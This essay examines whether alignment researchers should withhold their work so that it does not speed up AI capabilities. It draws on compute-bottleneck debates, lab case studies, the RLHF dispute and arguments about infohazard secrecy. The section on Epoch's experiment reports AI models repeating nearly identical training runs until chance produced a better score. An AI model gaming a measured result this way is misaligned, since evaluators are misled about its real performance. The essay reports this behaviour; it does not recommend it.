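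Forethought, a research organisation, argued a few months before Whitfill and Wu's paper that the bottleneck is probably mild, with ρ between −0.2 and 0. Unlike factory workers, who have to work at full scale, AI researchers can run smaller experiments, stop bad ones early and design better ones. Each gain in efficiency also lets them run more experiments on the same chips. Training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments anyone can run has fallen over ten years. If these large experiments were the bottleneck, Forethought argued, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and it hasn't.

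The findings of Gundlach and colleagues weaken that last argument. Measured progress could have stayed fast even if new discoveries had become rarer, because labs were running a 2017 invention on ever larger budgets. In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a lab benefits from better algorithms only up to the level its training compute can exploit. An idea published too early would then go unused until labs had enough compute.

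The spread of AI assistants inside labs offers a newer test, since it adds a lot of research labour in a short time. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic in 2026. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively credited AI assistance with 80% of the speed-up. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the analysis.

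METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, but compute for experiments is a separate matter. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a lab with more productive researchers has good reason to give them more compute for experiments, and that accounting for this brings AI's share of the acceleration below half. Tadepalli uses an equation from Ryan Greenblatt in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If outside ideas were equivalent to 1% more research labour, the lab would progress about 0.55% faster under this equation, a gain of two days a year. This estimate is reasonable for a stream of ordinary suggestions, but it would be far too low for an idea as important as the Transformer.

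Cunningham and colleagues also asked whether AI's help could make progress speed up indefinitely without more people or chips. By their rough calculation, this would require each one-point rise on an index of AI capabilities to raise research productivity by 15%. Since early 2025, each point has raised it by at most about 9%, though they think that figure is rising. They list compute shortages among the main reasons to doubt a runaway acceleration.

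Labs behave as if knowledge matters. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to withhold "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". A lab's secrets are worth more than an outsider's untested ideas, because the lab has already found out what works. Still, a company that believed only compute mattered would have had less reason to keep such secrets.

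### Two outside ideas that labs adopted

In 2023 a hobbyist's post led to a method that DeepSeek used in one of its leading models. The method was meant to stop language models from breaking down on texts longer than those in their training. Many models mark the position of each word by rotating the numbers that represent it, some quickly and some slowly, like the hands of a clock. On a long text, the slow rotations reach angles that never occurred in training. Researchers at Meta and a hobbyist known as kaiokendev independently found they could fit all the positions into the range used in training, but this made the positions of neighbouring words harder to tell apart.

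A Reddit user called bloc97 then proposed squeezing the slow rotations while leaving the fast ones almost alone. The post included code and a graph showing that an existing model could handle longer texts without further training. Within about two months, bloc97 and three co-authors developed the idea into a method called YaRN. DeepSeek later used it to extend the length of text DeepSeek-V3 could handle from about 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 128,000.

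YaRN is missing from Barnett's list for DeepSeek-V3, so the list may understate what outsiders contribute. But the hobbyist probably saved the labs months at most. Meta researchers published a closely related fix, which Barnett includes, in September 2023, three months after the Reddit post.

The other case is Muon, an optimizer, which is the rule for adjusting a network's parameters after each batch of training text. The standard optimizer, AdamW, adjusts each parameter separately, while Muon adjusts a whole grid of them together and evens out the adjustment so that a few directions don't dominate it. Keller Jordan introduced Muon in 2024 through a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed score as fast as possible. It set a new record, and anyone could rerun the code.

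The Chinese lab Moonshot AI reported in February 2025 that Muon needed about half the compute of AdamW, after its engineers made two changes so that it would work in larger models. They had to add another safeguard against instability before using it that July for Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters. A twofold gain is large by the standards of Gundlach and colleagues, and Muon went from a hobby-sized contest to a leading model in less than a year.

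These cases show that labs do adopt outsiders' ideas. They are still consistent with labs ignoring untested ideas, because both inventions came with a demonstration that a sceptical engineer could check in an afternoon. The inventors were also trying to make models better, which most alignment researchers are not.

### Finding an idea and making it work

Labs can now hand some of this work to AI models. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method. Each had 3,000 hours of chip time, worth thousands of dollars, and no internet access. Epoch compared the results with a recent human-invented method that neither had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, apparently by reusing older techniques, achieved 15% of the human method's gain once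 Epoch allowed for slower training. The method from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did not improve performance. Both models had repeated nearly identical runs until chance produced a better score.

Prime Intellect, an AI company, found something similar when it had AI agents work on a contest like the one that produced Muon. The best models did far better than the rest, but none invented a fundamentally new method. So cheap AI labour and a fair amount of compute don't yet guarantee good ideas, which counts against the view that ideas are never scarce.

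Epoch also tested newer models whose training data probably described the human method. GPT-6 Astra did best, with a partial copy of the method, but still fell short of the original result. Claude Fable 5.1 began to build the method but gave up after several bad results, even though the method was correct, and the model could test it and had no better plan. This is one task, and Owen and Bye expect models to improve quickly, but it shows the theory-practice gap directly.

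## What silence costs and what it saves

Leake thought alignment researchers could do harm by publishing even if their ideas were only reasonably good. Ryan Greenblatt replied with a hypothetical in which ten people work on capabilities for every one who works on safety, and both groups are equally able. If all the safety researchers switched to capabilities, that field would grow by 10%. If they stayed in safety but stopped publishing, and this made them half as productive, safety research output would fall by 50%.

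Greenblatt thought the real imbalance was larger than ten to one, which would make the first figure smaller. The 50% was only an example, and nobody has measured how much silence slows alignment research.

### A rough formula for the savings

Greenblatt gets 10% by treating safety researchers as if they did only capabilities work. To illustrate what silence might save, let s be the number of safety researchers per capabilities researcher, and k the share of safety work that spills over into capabilities. Let m be the value of that spillover compared with the same amount of ordinary capabilities work. If a month of the safety work that spills over helps capabilities as much as 20 months of deliberate capabilities work, m is 20.

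If capabilities researchers produce one unit of progress a year, spillover adds kms units. Complete silence would then remove this share of the total:

kms / (1 + kms)

The table gives the result if a twentieth of safety work spills over (k = 0.05), which is a guess.

| Safety researchers per capabilities researcher | m = 1 | m = 20 | m = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5% | 9% | 33% |
| 0.035 | 0.2% | 3% | 15% |
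| 0.006 | 0.03% | 0.6% | 3% |

The top row uses Greenblatt's ratio. The middle row uses a rough estimate of staffing at leading labs from Olson's *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (2026). Mentat's *Safety's rounding error* gives Olson's count as 373 full-time safety staff out of more than 11,000 employees. Some of those employees presumably do no research, so the ratio among researchers is probably higher. The bottom row compares the estimate in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) of about 600 people working full-time on technical AI safety with the older count of 100,000 capabilities researchers. Many of those capabilities researchers do little to bring general AI closer.

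The table probably overstates the savings, because it assumes that progress is proportional to research labour. In Greenblatt's equation for lab progress, which also includes compute, 10% more labour gives only about 5% more progress.

A percentage of alignment progress is not worth the same as a percentage of AI progress, so silence is not necessarily a mistake just because it slows alignment by 50% and AI by only 9%. It would be a mistake if all that mattered was how much useful safety work people finish before advanced AI arrives. Suppose AI arrives in ten years, and alignment would take eight at the present pace. Silence then moves the arrival of AI to year eleven and the alignment solution to year sixteen, which is a disaster. If alignment would have taken forty years anyway, it misses the deadline with or without silence, and silence at least gives governments an extra year to act.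 And if present alignment research achieves nothing, halving it does no harm.

A single value of m also doesn't show how unevenly gains are distributed across spillovers. If nearly all the benefit to capabilities comes from one spillover in fifty, staying silent about the other forty-nine prevents almost none of that benefit.

### The dispute over RLHF

Someone replied to Greenblatt that safety research can help capabilities far more than its small size would suggest, and gave reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) as the example. In RLHF, people compare a model's answers and choose the ones they prefer. A second model learns to predict their choices, and developers then train the original model to produce answers that the second model rates highly. OpenAI used RLHF to turn a text predictor into ChatGPT, which had an estimated 100 million monthly users two months after its release.

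Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI, had already defended the research in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023). He argued that safety researchers are few, aren't trying to speed AI up, and should expect to account for a small part of total progress. In a footnote added later, he guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models between 2017 and 2020 had accelerated progress by "a few tenths of a percent" and brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

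That effect is small for the world but very large for one person. If 10,000 people were doing relevant capabilities research at the time, an equal share would have been 0.01% each, and 0.3% is 30 times that. So even on Christiano's own estimate, m was far above 1 in this case. But the estimate includes language-model training as well as RLHF, and people argue about RLHF precisely because it mattered so much more than most alignment research. The average m must be much lower.

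In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Oliver Habryka argued that Christiano was underrating RLHF's effect, because RLHF was more or less the only difference between ChatGPT and the older GPT-3. ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft, which Habryka compared to an extra $10 billion of investment in capabilities. Christiano answered that ChatGPT succeeded because it was built for conversation and easy to access, and because the public hadn't noticed how good language models had become. He thought training on examples of good dialogue would have had a very similar effect.

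Habryka and Christiano disagreed less about the size of the harm than it first appeared. Habryka put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so an extra $10 billion was an increase of 2–5%. Christiano accepted that, and guessed that it would bring general AI forward by one or two weeks, or by less than one if the increase lasted a single year. Habryka thought this money did three to five times as much harm as average AI investment, because more of it went directly towards general AI. Multiplying the two guesses brings general AI forward by ten weeks at most, though Habryka also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race between companies much worse.

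The evidence on whether something else could have replaced RLHF is poor. Habryka cited Sydney, Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, as an "economically unviable" model that had apparently gone through ordinary training on chat transcripts instead, but this account of its training was an outsider's guess. OpenAI had also released two versions of an earlier model, one with RLHF and one without. Christiano had seen comparisons that suggested a real but modest difference, while another commenter found ChatGPT far better at dialogue than the version without RLHF. The models may also have differed in other ways.

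Christiano also expected that John Schulman's team, which he believed had built ChatGPT, would have come up with RLHF or something equally good without him. Habryka replied that Schulman cared about safety too, and would probably have stayed away from RLHF if someone had argued forcefully that it would help companies sell AI. If Habryka is right, one researcher's restraint would have achieved little, but a community-wide norm might have achieved more.

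Only a norm against doing the research could have kept RLHF from OpenAI. Christiano and his colleagues developed it there, so the company would have had it even if they had never published. The case is good evidence that alignment research can contribute to AI capabilities, but weak evidence that it does so through papers and forum posts.

Christiano also claims that developing RLHF had benefits. Researchers could not test whether RLHF fails in dangerous ways until somebody had built it, and several more ambitious proposals use the same techniques. One is debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge a question too hard to judge alone. A commenter objected that Christiano's work had no effect if others would have invented RLHF anyway, and did harm if they would not have. Christiano replied that most science has an effect only by making things happen sooner, and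 that the harm still has to be weighed against the benefits.

Christiano also doubts that delaying AI by a day now gains a full day overall. In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, he guesses that if better language-model agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, speed up AI by a day now, later progress will slow by half a day because the easy improvements will already have been made. He also guesses that a day is worth at least twice as much once AI is very powerful, since researchers can then study dangerous behaviour directly. If both guesses are right, the acceleration does no net harm. He allows that the later slowdown could be anywhere from nothing to nine tenths of a day, and at the low end of that range the acceleration does harm. The slowdown would also be smaller if the acceleration came from hardware, where progress depends on factories.

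### What alignment loses

Lawrence Chan, commenting as LawrenceC on Leake's post, traced the disagreement to three questions: how useful alignment research is, how often it produces capabilities insights by accident, and how much insights matter compared with experiments. Chan thought alignment research had so far produced very few of these accidental insights, possibly none. Chan asked Leake for a few clear examples, reasoning that they would persuade enough people to stop publishing to make up for the attention the examples attracted. Chan suggested that a trusted third party could check any examples that were too dangerous to name.

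Chan argues that alignment researchers depend more on criticism than other AI researchers do, because they have fewer tests to reveal their mistakes. If so, the same amount of secrecy does more harm to alignment research. Someone who keeps a theory of how an AI might deceive its developers to themselves may spend years on a mistake that a colleague would have spotted in an afternoon.

Beren Millidge found the case for secrecy persuasive when he entered the field but later turned against it. In *Strong Infohazard Norms Lead To Predictable Failure Modes* (2023), he recalls people telling him they had an extremely dangerous idea that had in fact been in the literature for years, with mixed results. They hadn't searched properly because they saw little point in researching an idea they didn't intend to pursue. Several doctoral students may also have tried and abandoned an idea that appears unpublished,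 since failed experiments rarely become papers. People who never learn that their idea was already published or tried go on thinking that dangerous ideas are easy to find.

Secrecy also rewards researchers for believing their ideas are dangerous. Someone who claims to have a dangerous idea looks both brilliant and responsible, and nobody can check the claim. Millidge describes organisations where access to secret projects became a mark of rank, colleagues couldn't discuss their work, and leaders could defend decisions by citing reasons they weren't free to share. He had also seen people discourage others from sharing AI papers that were already public, which left alignment researchers knowing less about the systems they were trying to make safe. These are one person's observations, and he doesn't measure how often any of this happened, but the incentive he describes is plausible.

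The usual remedy is to share ideas only within a trusted circle. Millidge thinks such a circle would soon have too many ideas to judge, and would leave out most of the people who could help. Modern AI took off after AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network. If later advances had been shared only with the experts of that year, almost none of the people who have contributed since would have entered the field. A commenter on Millidge's essay replied that a few people often supply a field's founding ideas, and everyone else is needed mainly to work out the consequences. That may be true, but someone would still have to identify those few people in advance.

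Silence affects newcomers more immediately, because without public work to show, they find it hard to get a job or a grant. It also gives universities little reason to take the field seriously. When *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) asked people in AI safety about the field's mistakes, insularity was among the more common answers, though there was no consensus and secrecy is only one possible cause of insularity.

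307th's *I Would Have Solved Alignment* describes a community so afraid of speeding up AI that it avoids doing anything. One example is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which decided in 2018 to keep most of its research private by default. The essay quotes someone involved, who later said that MIRI's leaders, Soares and Yudkowsky, had a way of thinking that was good for both alignment and capabilities. The worry was that it would spread to OpenAI if they talked to other alignment researchers. The person now thought that they'd had too little evidence for this and should have shared more.

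307th argues that individual restraint can slow AI down but can't stop it, and leaves readers to estimate the size of the slowdown. One reply complained that 307th's essay exaggerates and treats a varied community as if it had one opinion. Outsiders also can't easily judge what was lost through MIRI's silence, because they don't know what MIRI withheld.

Labs keep alignment research private too, for commercial reasons. In *Notes*, Daniel Tan (2026) suspects that they have an "internal warehouse" of alignment science they can never publish because it would reveal too much about how they train their models after pretraining. Tan suggests this may be why Anthropic wrote so little about how it shapes the motivations of its model Claude. If such a warehouse exists, outside researchers may be spending time rediscovering what the labs already know.

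Tan has also described how outsiders can influence a lab that is rushing ahead with a limited safety budget. They can show that a problem matters more than the lab assumed, or that it is easier to solve. Both require them to share their results.

### Useful work and dangerous work

The critics' two main claims are hard to reconcile. They say that publishing does little harm because nobody pays attention, and that silence does great harm because colleagues need the work. Most papers probably make no difference to alignment or capabilities. The papers that alignment researchers would miss are good enough for people to build on, and those are also the most likely to help a lab. The critic who had asked Wentworth how unnoticed research could help alignment added that obscure work can't attract money or talent either.

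307th uses the same connection to argue for openness. Working out how to build an aligned general intelligence involves working out how to build a general intelligence, so researchers who avoid every idea with implications for capabilities will also avoid any that might have solved alignment.

Suppose only a tenth of safety work is useful, and half of that tenth spills over into capabilities. The value of k is still 0.05, and with Greenblatt's ratio and m at 20, silence about the spillover still prevents 9% of capabilities progress. But it now withholds half of the useful safety work. Holding back only the dangerous results doesn't avoid this loss, because in this example every dangerous result is also useful.

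Work on what goals an AI should have may matter a great deal for alignment without making any model stronger. A paper can also be useful to alignment researchers before it is useful to engineers at a lab, because the researchers will read an untested argument that the engineers would ignore. For research that is useful to both groups, Wentworth's critic openly accepted the risk of speeding up AI. They thought AI was more likely to turn out well if it came from theoretical understanding than from trial and error, even if it came sooner. That position is reasonable only if the theory helps people control AI and not just build it.

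### Rules for publishing

Most critics of heavy secrecy would still keep some ideas private. Leogao and Chan see little danger in sharing untested high-level ideas, but Chan would hesitate to share a training trick that is cheap to use and has been shown to work in experiments. Millidge says that someone who finds a completely new way to speed up training a hundredfold should generally not share it.

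A reply to 307th's essay proposes that researchers keep some ideas private until someone else publishes them, and then discuss them freely. The proposal applies to ideas that, if true, are important and that anyone who builds general AI will have to discover. A longer wait delays the labs more, but it also leaves other alignment researchers without the idea for longer, possibly for years. The person who proposed this finds such decisions stressful and never knows whether they were right, but still prefers making them to following a blanket policy.

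People who decide alone whether to publish will tend to publish too much. If twenty researchers have the same idea and each judges the danger separately, the one who underestimates it most will post it. Asking a few others first would help, but Wentworth points out that an idea twenty people have had will probably not stay secret for long.

Chan therefore suggests that researchers form high-trust working groups, such as research organisations, and share everything within them. He also suggests that they consider the side effects before releasing results more widely in stages. Many alignment organisations already do this. It gives members the criticism they need, but it doesn't help newcomers who don't belong to a group.

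Commenters under Leake's post tried to design something larger. One proposed a forum where readers must declare that they are about to open a sensitive post, and where the system alerts administrators if an account opens too many. Someone pointed out that a leaker could take screenshots. Another suggested encrypting each post so that only chosen people could read it, and someone replied that people lose their encryption keys. The commenter who proposed the forum had begun by doubting that any such system could work, because a community big enough to compete with the labs would attract spies, and one divided into cells small enough to keep them out would lose the lively discussion that research needs.

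Even if nothing leaks, silence can reveal that a subject is important. In 1940, American and British physicists voluntarily stopped publishing on nuclear fission. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that this very active subject had disappeared from the journals, and cited its absence in a letter urging Stalin to build an atomic bomb.
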